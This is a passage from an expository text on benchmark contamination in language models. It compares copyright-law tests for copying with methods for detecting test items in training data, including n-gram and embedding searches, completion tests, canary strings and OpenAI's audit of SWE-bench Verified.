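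If the questions with new numbers are as hard as the originals, Model A's success on roughly a third of the original items depended on their particular numbers and answers. It still solved 61% of the changed questions, so it can do much of the arithmetic. We can't tell from the profile which of its original answers came from memory. But the published items would rank the models in the wrong order, since Model A leads by six points on the exact text and trails by 27 once the numbers change.

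That reading depends heavily on the new questions being as hard as the originals. If the tester had replaced 12 times 15 with 17 times 23, which is harder, even a solver that worked out the answers would have made more mistakes. She can match the size of the numbers and the amount of carrying, or she can give both versions to a model that finished training before anyone wrote the questions. If that model's score also drops by 33 points, the new questions are simply harder.

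Model B's level profile supports the claim that it can do this kind of arithmetic, but doesn't show that it never trained on the items. It may have seen all 200 and learned the method from them, which wouldn't undermine a claim about arithmetic skill. It may also have trained on synthetic rewrites with other numbers and settings, in which case only the last row tests it on anything unfamiliar. A profile that stayed level through the new settings and then fell would suggest shallow generalization.

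A fall at the reworded questions would be harder to interpret. The model might have needed the exact words to trigger its memory, or the new wording might have confused it. (A later section covers experiments of this kind on real models, where such problems come up constantly.)

### Copying as saved effort

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, proposed a mathematical version of the comparison step for copyright cases. Their idea is to measure how much easier it is to produce the second work with the first one at hand than without it. They measure effort by the length of a computer program, plus a small charge for the time it runs. If a program M takes t steps to produce a work y from some background material b, its cost in bits is

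|M| + ⌈log t⌉

where |M| is the program's length and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The lowest cost that any program can achieve is LK(y | b), named after the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Andrey Kolmogorov. Now let x be the original work, y the alleged copy, and bg the background that everyone is free to use. The similarity of the two works is the saving that access to x brings:

DerSim(x, y | bg) = LK(y | bg) − LK(y | bg, x)

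The result is zero if x is no help in producing y, and it rises to the full effort of producing y if y is a copy of x. Scheffler and colleagues leave the threshold for infringement to the courts.

The penalty for running time stops a tiny program from trying every possible text until it reaches the right one. The penalty is logarithmic, so doubling the running time adds only one bit. A heavier penalty would reward hard work, which *Feist* ruled out as a basis for copyright. The procedure does not use edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, because that measure treats a copied list of facts like a copied novel.

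Filtration puts the unprotected parts of both works into the background, bg, where both programs can use them without adding to their own length. For example, a jeweler once sued over a bee-shaped pin, and the court found that the arrangement of the jewels followed from the size of the bee and of the stones. A program given those sizes can work out the arrangement, so access to the original pin barely shortens it. Merger therefore needs no special rule, because when an idea has only a few sensible expressions, a short program can list them all.

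Finding the shortest possible program would mean searching through far too many programs to be practical, so Scheffler and colleagues suggest a contest for actual trials. The plaintiff submits the shortest program she can find that uses the original, the defendant submits the shortest he can find that doesn't, and the court takes the difference in length. They report that their definition agrees with the rulings in several well-known cases, including *Altai*. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because they take the courts' findings as inputs. For *Altai*, they assume that the best programs with and without ADAPTER have similar lengths, which directly implies low similarity.

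For the baker item, let x be the training text with its printed solution and let y be the model's output. The background contains the tester's question and ordinary arithmetic. If the model outputs only "45", a program can print that number using six bits and a short instruction. Access to the training text can't save more than this, and it probably saves less because the background already includes arithmetic. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, which needs about ten bits. So a short matching answer can never be strong evidence of copying by this measure.

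The result is different for a longer output, such as a printed solution of 60 words that the model reproduces exactly. Scheffler and colleagues cite an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of about 11.8 bits for an English word. At that rate, describing the 60 words takes about 700 bits without access to the printed solution and very few with it. The true figure without access is lower because words in a sentence are partly predictable from one another, and lower still once the forced steps are in the background, but it is still much larger than six bits.

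The result depends on what the background contains, and someone can manipulate that. In an example from the paper, a defendant asks to include two strings that look random separately but combine to form the disputed work. Something similar could happen in a benchmark dispute without any bad intent. If a reworded copy of the baker item counts as ordinary background, access to the original saves nothing, and the item appears harmless. Both parties also need to know all of the background, so the method doesn't suit cases that involve trade secrets. Outside testers face much the same problem when developers don't release their training data.

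A larger limitation for testing is that the definition concerns the best possible program, not the model. A model might recall 45 even though calculating it would be easy. The formula can indicate how much a training text *could* have helped, but finding out whether it did takes an experiment such as the accuracy profile.

### Where the analogy fails

Copyright doesn't protect ideas, but some claims about models are claims about ideas. Altai won although the plan for its component came from ADAPTER through Arney. If Altai had claimed to have invented that plan, the claim would have been false despite the court's ruling. A tester who wants to know whether a model invented a method must count a borrowed method as retrieval, even if every word and number is new. In the formula, this means taking the method out of the background, so that learning it from x counts as a saving. This matters for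 new proofs and scientific results, but not for the baker question, because nobody would credit a model with inventing its arithmetic.

The two fields also differ when the copying was unnecessary. Copyright law makes no allowance for a songwriter who copied a melody but could have written one himself, whereas a tester needs to know whether the model could have answered without copying. If a model trained on the baker item but would have answered it correctly anyway, the exposure effect for that item is zero, and the score is accurate even though the item was contaminated.

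Short answers are also a problem. A court can infer copying from striking similarity, but an answer like 45 is too short for a match to be striking. Shared mistakes partly solve this, as they did in *Feist*. If a misprinted answer key gave 54, a model that also answered 54 would be suspected of copying. Matching a key that gave 135 would be weaker evidence, because 135 is the number of rolls sold, and a careless solver could give that answer without having seen the key.

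Finally, a court has to decide a single dispute and find the defendant either liable or not. A tester usually wants an average over many items, and can estimate that exposure added about 33 points without determining what caused any single answer. Random errors about individual items tend to cancel out in the average, but systematic errors don't. If a tester's rewritten questions are all slightly too hard, she will overestimate memorization no matter how many she writes.

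### Whether a memorized text is a copy

Lawyers and computer scientists are arguing about whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it. The argument is relevant to testing because evaluators may too readily treat a model's ability to recite a question as proof that its score on that question is worthless.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a text is a copy of that text in the sense copyright law uses. Under their definition, which Haviv and colleagues quote, a model has memorized a text if a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. If they are right, anyone who downloads the weights would be making another copy, even if nobody ever prompted the model for the text. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, also treat memorization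 as a legal problem separate from whether an exception such as fair use covers the training.

Two European courts gave opposite answers within a week of each other on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) in the High Court in London on November 4. Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy as soon as Stability had made it. Smith called this "entirely misconceived" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). In her view the weights were the product of learned patterns and features and "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Training had involved copying Getty's images, but she considered this irrelevant to what the finished model contained. In benchmark terms, exposure to the images did not establish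 that the model had memorized them.

Getty had dropped its primary infringement claim at the very end of the proceedings, so her ruling covered only secondary infringement, which means dealing in copies that already infringe. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Smith allowed Getty to appeal on that point. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

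In the German case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich (LG München I) held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* that it could establish memorization by comparing the lyrics with the output from a simple prompt. It also held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself a reproduction. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce recognizable lyrics.

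PwC's *LG München* explains that the court also had to rule out coincidence, and did so because the lyrics were long and complex. That reasoning would not work for the baker question, because a model can reach the answer, 45, by arithmetic. It could work for a long question that a model recites word for word, though Xu and colleagues' results suggest that such a model may still get the answer wrong.

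The ruling against OpenAI is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The regional court later reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno in its judgment of July 31, LG München I (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information about the original.

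The London and Munich courts may have disagreed partly because they saw different evidence. In Munich, a simple prompt was enough to produce the lyrics. In London, according to Haviv and colleagues, Getty got Stable Diffusion to produce its trademark with prompts that imitated the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. But the judges also disagreed in principle about whether learned patterns can amount to a stored copy, which better evidence wouldn't have settled.

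American courts have not yet ruled on the question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Cooper also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) They describe memorization in terms of probabilities. For most passages, a model gives some weight to many continuations, but for a memorized passage, a single continuation dominates. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reproduced the first Harry Potter book almost word for word when it always chose the most probable next token.

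They warn against generalizing about what models memorize, even for a single model, because it may have memorized one training text and kept little that is specific to another. A tester who extracts ten items from a benchmark has therefore learned only about those ten. Lemley and Cooper find their own prediction unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

Haviv and colleagues take the opposite view from Cooper and Grimmelmann and support it with two comparisons. They doubt that an encrypted file counts as a copy if nobody has the key, even though it holds all the information in the original. Researchers have also reconstructed images from scans of people's brains, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture. In both cases, the result depends on what the person doing the reconstruction supplies.

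They argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model may memorize a phone number, which copyright doesn't protect. It may also infringe by drawing a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that appears in no training image. Similarly, a model can memorize a benchmark item's stock phrasing without any effect on its score, and it can score higher because its training data contained a semantic duplicate of the item, even if it can't recite any of the original.

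Haviv and colleagues would rather judge outputs, and one of the questions they propose is whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. A model would almost certainly not produce a full set of song lyrics without having seen them, but any model that can do the arithmetic would produce the baker's 45 without having seen the question. Whether a model can do the arithmetic has to be tested on other questions.

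## Searching the training data for test questions

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders can rarely do this. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 models in October 2024 and found that developers had reported on overlap between training and test data for only nine. For four of those nine, the developers did so by releasing the training data.

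Someone who has the data still has to decide what counts as a match. Searching for shared wording takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses reworded copies. A search for shared meaning finds more matches but depends much more on judgment.

### Matching words

The usual search looks for n-gram overlap, which is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens that appears in both a test item and a training document. It has five steps:

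1. Normalize the text. The software converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation, so that trivial differences in formatting don't hide a match.
2. Choose n. A small n produces more false alarms, and a large n misses more copies.
3. Index the training data. The software records every n-gram in the data once, so it can look up a test item's n-grams without rereading trillions of words.
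4. Set a threshold. Each item gets a score, such as the share of its words that lie inside matching n-grams, and the searcher flags items that score above some value.
5. Act on the result. Before training, developers can delete the matching documents. After training, they can drop the flagged items from the benchmark or report two scores, one for flagged items and one for the rest.

The baker question from the previous section has 20 words, and therefore 13 sequences of eight words. Suppose n is 8 and the training data contains these two texts:

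| Training text | Longest sequence shared with the baker question | Flagged? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A café buys 80 rolls and sells three quarters of the rolls. How many are left? | 11 words, from "and sells" to "are left" | Yes | 20 |
| Fifteen rolls fit on a tray, and a bakery bakes 12 full trays. If customers buy 75% of the rolls, how many remain? | 5 words, "of the rolls how many" | No | 45 |

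The search wrongly flags the café question, which covers 11 of the baker question's 20 words, a score of 55%, but has a different answer and leaves out the trays. It misses the second text, which is the same problem in other words. Changing n to 13 or 5 corrects only one of these errors. At 13 the search no longer flags the café question but still misses the reworded one, and at 5 it flags both.

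*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) surveys past practice and shows that developers have chosen very different settings. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI counted an item as contaminated if a single n-gram matched, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, in 2023, it looked for three random 50-character strings from each item. Google's rule for PaLM required more than 70% of an item's n-grams to match. For Llama 2, Meta allowed up to four mismatched tokens within a match. Many of these developers reported a great deal of overlap but little effect on scores, and models sometimes did worse on the flagged items. This could be because contamination is mostly harmless, or because the rules were flagging the wrong items.

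### Judging a search by what the model gains

Singh and colleagues argued that a useful search should pick out items on which exposure helped the model. Their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), estimates the performance gain as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the search did not flag. Suppose a search flags half of a benchmark, and a model gets 90% of the flagged items right and 60% of the others. Its overall score is 75%, so the estimated gain is 15 points. If it did equally well on both halves, the gain would be zero and the matches would probably be harmless.

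They tried many thresholds for each model and benchmark, and chose the one with the highest value of

z = gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of unflagged items. If two thresholds give the same gain, this formula favors the one that flags fewer items.

The tests covered four overlap measures, 13 benchmarks and seven models, namely four sizes of Meta's Llama 1 and three of the open Pythia family. The best measure, which was new, scores each item only by its longest match. It detected a significant gain for 54 of the 91 model-benchmark combinations, compared with 33 to 37 for the three older measures. It was also the only one to detect any gain on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics set MATH or on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. Word problems are full of fragments like "a mosaic with chips of", and a measure that adds up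 scattered fragments can give a high score to an item that nobody copied.

Short sequences worked better than long ones. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, shortening them from 10 tokens to 8 raised the share of items with any match from 33.8% to 67.9%, and the added items also contributed to the gain. The search missed items that mattered when it ignored sequences that appeared only once in the training data. With the best settings, the estimated gain for the largest Llama model was 18 points on HumanEval (programming tasks) and 25 on Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). For the Pythia models, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers had probably underestimated the effect of contamination in many earlier releases.

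These gains are weaker evidence than exposure effects, because nobody trained the same models without the flagged items. The method compares a model's performance on different questions, and the questions that people copy most may also be easier. Choosing the settings that produce the largest gain could make this problem worse, since a search that happened to flag easy questions would show a large gain. The method also can't explain why a gain is missing. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of items for the Pythia models without any significant gain. Either the matches were meaningless or those models were too weak to benefit from them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend that people also read some of the flagged items.

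### Matching meaning

None of these measures can reliably find a reworded copy. A searcher can instead compare texts by meaning, using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers (its embedding). The model's training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

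cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96. The maximum is 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Two texts can be highly similar without posing the same problem. The café question would probably score high against the baker question because both are about selling rolls. Researchers therefore use embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test question, and then have a person or a language model judge whether the problems are the same.

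Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, that training on reworded test items can greatly raise scores. They had a language model reword test items until an overlap search no longer detected them, then trained small models on the results. Llama 2 13B improved from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. CodeLlama 13B improved from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. The models went through the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, which is extreme exposure, so gains this large may not occur in ordinary training.

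Researchers compared detectors on 200 pairs of MMLU questions from algebra, sociology and US history. In half the pairs, one question was a rewording of the other, and the rest were paired at random. Each detector received an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real rewordings with the share of real rewordings that the detector flags. The score ranges from 0, when a detector finds no rewordings, to 1, when it makes no mistakes. A search for shared sequences of ten words scored 0 in all three subjects. One embedding model scored 0.985 on algebra and sociology but 0.805 on US history, where another scored only 0.111. A similarity cutoff of 0.8 worked well for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while a cutoff of 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra.

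Embedding search followed by a judgment from GPT-4 scored between 0.94 and 0.97 in every subject. That test was rather easy, though, because random pairs are simple to reject. It doesn't show how well GPT-4 would handle a near miss like the café question.

Yang and colleagues applied their detector to published training sets and found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic set written by an OpenAI model. MATH's training set contained rewordings of 79 of its test questions. For example, the test question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" appeared in the training set as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" They also found a pair in GSM8K that differed only in names and numbers, and left open whether such pairs are contamination. Such a pair belongs in the row for new numbers in the five-level table for the baker item.

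### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

In February 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data for semantic duplicates on a much larger scale. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data, drawn from each source in proportion to its size, and all the data used to turn the base model into a chat model. This gave them roughly 350 million pieces of text to compare with each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, they took the 100 closest matches for each item and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each match was a semantic duplicate. They then trained smaller models to reproduce its judgments.

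They found at least one semantic duplicate for each of the 257 MBPP tasks they used, and for 77.5% of 468 problems from the competitive programming site CodeForces. Almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 only about 60 to 85% were. They found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the solver must identify the culprit.

The exact copies of ZebraLogic described earlier were concentrated among the harder puzzles. At least 70% of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger had a copy in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 18% after the first stage of post-training to 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles probably caused the final rise of 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning might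 have raised the score without them, but nobody has tested this. A basic n-gram search could have found these copies, so they suggest a gap in the Olmo team's checks rather than a weakness of n-grams.

The 77.5% figure for CodeForces could be too low or too high. It is probably too low in one respect, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data and more searching kept turning up more duplicates. Counting only the closest match for each problem reduced the share to 28.4%.

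But checking more pairs gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one false duplicate in 100 comparisons for an item that has no real ones. This is a good reason to have a stronger model or a person check the flagged pairs again.

The definition of a duplicate matters even more. For MBPP, the judge had to look for the same task, or a harder one whose solution would also solve the test task. Under the looser instructions for CodeForces, two problems counted as related if training on one could help to solve the other, and a shared key insight was enough. The 77.5% may therefore include problems that are good preparation for the test problem rather than copies of it.

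### Whether the duplicates raise scores

To find out whether duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, which means that they gave the finished model some further training. They used duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, along with worked solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark. In this table of scores in percent, the reworded MuSR items are the most heavily altered version, and the reworded ZebraLogic items are simple paraphrases:

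| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded: trained half / other half | Related benchmark: before / exact / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 27.7 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.5 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 49.2 / 67.0 |

The study's clearest case of shallow generalization is its result on MuSR. The model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries it had trained on and by just as much on those it hadn't. Recall of particular items can't explain that, so the model must have learned something about MuSR mysteries in general. But what it learned didn't help on True Detective, another benchmark of detective stories.

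The results for exact copies of MBPP look much more like memorization. The model gained 16.6 points on the half of the tasks it had trained on and only 2.4 on the other half. Reworded copies helped about equally on both halves and also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, an exception to the general pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the varied solutions in the reworded copies forced the model to learn something more general. They also warn that the MBPP results are noisy, since the two halves already differed by about six points before training. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases had almost no effect, and duplicates that combined three kinds of change lowered the score to about 28%.

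The model may have improved on MuSR because it learned from the worked solutions how Claude Opus 4.5 reasons through a mystery, regardless of which mysteries it trained on. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions to the exact copies, the score was 82.5% instead of 87.1%, so the choice of teacher model made some difference. As a control, the researchers trained the model on texts from Olmo's own data that were only similar to MuSR items, and the score stayed between 65% and 69%. But those texts contained no mysteries of this type, so the control can't separate the effect of the puzzles from the effect of the solutions.

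In a further experiment with less contamination, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the Olmo 3 base model on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same set with 500 replaced by reworded MuSR items, four for each of 125 mysteries. On those 125 mysteries, the contaminated model scored 66.4% and the clean one 51.2%. On the other 125, they scored 54.4% and 48.8%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, the contaminated model was again well ahead on the mysteries it had trained on, but the clean model did better on the rest. In the February version of the paper, the researchers called the evidence for wider gains at this level of contamination mixed.

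The paper calls the dose realistic, based on an estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. But an appendix puts the frequency of semantic duplicates at no more than one in a million pieces of text. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the experiment used far more duplicates than a model would normally encounter.

These are also small models, and it isn't obvious how the results would change with size. On about half of the combinations that Singh and colleagues examined, larger models gained more from contamination, but on some benchmarks they gained less, perhaps because they already did well. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their study as a debunking of AI progress. They think rising benchmark scores reflect both real improvement and growing amounts of test-like training data. (A later section covers experiments that control the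 dose during training more fully.)

### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S disclosed that they had accidentally trained it on reworded test questions. Soofi S is an open German and English model with about 30 billion weights, built by a German research consortium. Its training data included a dataset of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). Shortly after release, outside readers noticed that the dataset also contained English and German paraphrases of questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, including its most widely used subset, GPQA Diamond.

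GPQA has no training portion, but the website that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default. The developers' software selected files by that label, so it mistakenly added the whole test to the dataset. Three other benchmarks got into the dataset the same way, though the developers had not reported scores on any of them.

The paraphrases hadn't been apparent from the scores. During the stage of training that included them, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. That gain of 11.1 points didn't stand out, because over the same stage the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Some of the GPQA gain may have been real learning, but Droste and colleagues can't say how much because they have no comparison run without the paraphrases. They removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for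 every model they compared.

They now check each benchmark against a list of the files actually meant for training, which addresses their mistake. Before training, they also search the final data for n-gram overlap with all their evaluations. That search probably wouldn't have caught the GPQA questions, because Yang and colleagues found that searching for ten-word sequences detected neither rewordings nor translations.

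The error was found because the dataset was public. When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to test the model itself, and developers sometimes do so too. According to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks in that software benchmark. One difficulty with such tests is that a model can complete a text that shares no n-gram with its training data.

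### Comparison without filtration

An ordinary n-gram search performs only the last of Walker's three steps, comparison, and skips abstraction and filtration. It flags the café question because of stock phrases, which a court would have excluded as scènes à faire. It doesn't flag the reworded baker question, even though the numbers and the answer are the same. Altai's rewritten program would also have passed such a search, but the court compared its structure as well.

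A searcher can add some filtration to an n-gram search. Counting only the longest match stops scattered stock phrases from adding up. The searcher can also ignore sequences that appear in many unrelated documents, since those are probably stock phrases. Singh and colleagues tried the opposite filter, which ignored rare sequences, and it missed real contamination as a result.

Spiesberger and colleagues' instructions for judging CodeForces problems come much closer to the full legal procedure. The judge had to strip away the story to find the underlying task, which resembles abstraction, and could not count a problem as related just because it used the same common technique, which resembles filtration. But a shared key insight did count, although copyright law would treat it as an idea that anyone may use. Counting it makes sense if a CodeForces score is meant to measure whether a model can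 find such insights itself, but is too strict if the score is only meant to measure whether the model can apply them.

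## Testing the model for signs of prior exposure

When a developer keeps its training data secret, a tester can still look for traces of a benchmark in the model. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need the probability the model gives to each token of a text. Anyone can compute these probabilities from published weights, but companies often withhold them for closed models. In every test, the tester looks for behavior that would be unlikely without exposure, and so also has to estimate what an unexposed model would do.

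### Completing an item from its opening

The simplest test gives the model the first half of an item and checks whether it writes the second half word for word. A long text has so many possible continuations that a model would almost never produce the right one by chance. But some continuations are much easier to guess. The baker question ends with "How many are left?", as many other word problems do, so a model could guess that ending without having seen the question.

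In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how far a tester can trust a completion as evidence that a model was trained on the text. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and collected the 151,598 passages for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they instead deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed about 1%, but this filter removed almost a third of the training data.

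The surviving completions had three causes. Many deleted passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. For example, a genealogy website asked the same questions about one surname after another, so deleting the passage on the McSweeney family left similar ones in place. The weaker filter also left shorter overlaps, because it removed only complete 50-token matches. Other passages were predictable, such as a list that counts upward in Roman numerals. Predictable text made up a growing share of the completions as the filter became stricter. Liu and colleagues found no completion that required more creativity than continuing a pattern or reconstructing a passage from similar ones.

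These results are a serious problem for a plaintiff who has to prove that a developer trained on one particular document. They matter less to someone testing for contamination, because exposure includes seeing either the item or an equivalent. A near-duplicate with the same numbers and answer would count, though one with different numbers might not. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a set of slides about the work, Liu (2025) still describes completion as strong evidence that a text was in the training data.

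A model may complete a passage it has never seen because the text is predictable. To check for such false alarms, Liu and colleagues gave the passages to GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data. If both models complete a passage, it is probably predictable. For a benchmark, the best comparison is a model that finished training before the questions were published.

Completion tests also miss a lot of prior exposure. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tried one on Qwen2.5-Math, a small mathematics model whose developers had confirmed training it on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They gave it the first 40% of each question and 16 attempts to complete it. For GSM8K, the closest attempts had an average overlap of 0.55 with the original text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For reworded versions of the same questions, the overlap was only 0.21.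 In practice, the rewording is usually in the training data rather than the test, but it creates the same mismatch.

A dishonest developer could train a model to memorize a text without including the text's exact wording in the training data. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on garbled copies of a recent text, in which about half the tokens had been replaced with random ones. The copies looked like nonsense and shared no long run of tokens with the text, so an n-gram search of the training data would have found nothing. Yet even a model with half a billion weights learned to reproduce the text word for word.

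### Guessing a hidden option

A related test hides part of a multiple-choice question. Reddy and Karmakar took 513 MMLU questions, replaced one wrong option in each with a blank, told the model which option was correct and asked for the missing text. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases on average (range 0 to 21.4%). In a second test, which hid the longest significant word in the question, the models restored it 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar flagged a question if a model restored that word or at least half of the hidden option. They flagged 72.5% of the questions on average and concluded that the models had memorized the vast majority.

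The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers assumed that an unexposed model would restore half an option about 5% of the time and a hidden word almost never, as if it chose words at random. But context often gives the answer away. In the baker question, the test would hide "quarters", and most readers could complete "sells three ___ of the rolls". If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, the hidden one may well be 30. The study has no comparison with questions written after the models were trained, which would show how often the models can guess correctly.

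One of the six results, DeepSeek-R1's, also looks like a technical fault. The model restored nothing exactly in either test but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, which Reddy and Karmakar interpret as a distributed form of memory. In another of their experiments, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so their software may have misread its answers. The exact matches on wrong options are better evidence than the 72.5%, because a wrong option can be almost anything and is therefore hard to guess.

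### Arbitrary details

Copyright courts treat striking similarity and shared errors as strong evidence of copying, and the same reasoning applies to models. When a model continues a list of Roman numerals and its output matches an existing text, the match is like independent creation, since any competent writer would produce the same continuation. But if the model reproduces an arbitrary detail, such as a long wrong answer that matches a mistake in the answer key, prior exposure is the only plausible explanation.

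Some benchmark designers put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If they don't, a model may later be able to recite the string, which it could not have worked out by reasoning. Even then, the model may have learned the string from a page that discussed the benchmark without including its questions. A model's failure to recite the string is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the questions, since people often copy them without the string.

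### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company came to suspect contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

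OpenAI then used one model to question others. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, the bug report, the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what it knew, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information came out. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

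| Model | What it was given | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and part of a sentence from the bug report | The fix, with the right class, method and new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and a short description of the change | The file and method names, a code comment word for word, and the four lines of code that the fix removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the bug report and the fix word for word, including a new pattern for valid usernames |

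The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest of the three. The hint described what should happen when a username is missing, so a check for a missing username was a natural guess, although the fix also checked for a missing password. The other two are much closer to striking similarity. Few programmers would independently write the same comment, and a model can't work out the bug from a task number alone.

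The models may have learned these details from the projects' public code and discussions rather than from the benchmark. That would still be contamination, because the fixes are the benchmark's answers. But OpenAI reported only that the models could reproduce "certain tasks", not how many, so the audit doesn't show how much of the benchmark each model had memorized.

Many failures on SWE-bench Verified had nothing to do with either memory or ability. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

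- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One task, from the code checker Pylint, failed any solution that lacked a function called get_annotation, a name that the bug report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the report hadn't requested. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one problem, but its tests covered three.
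- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

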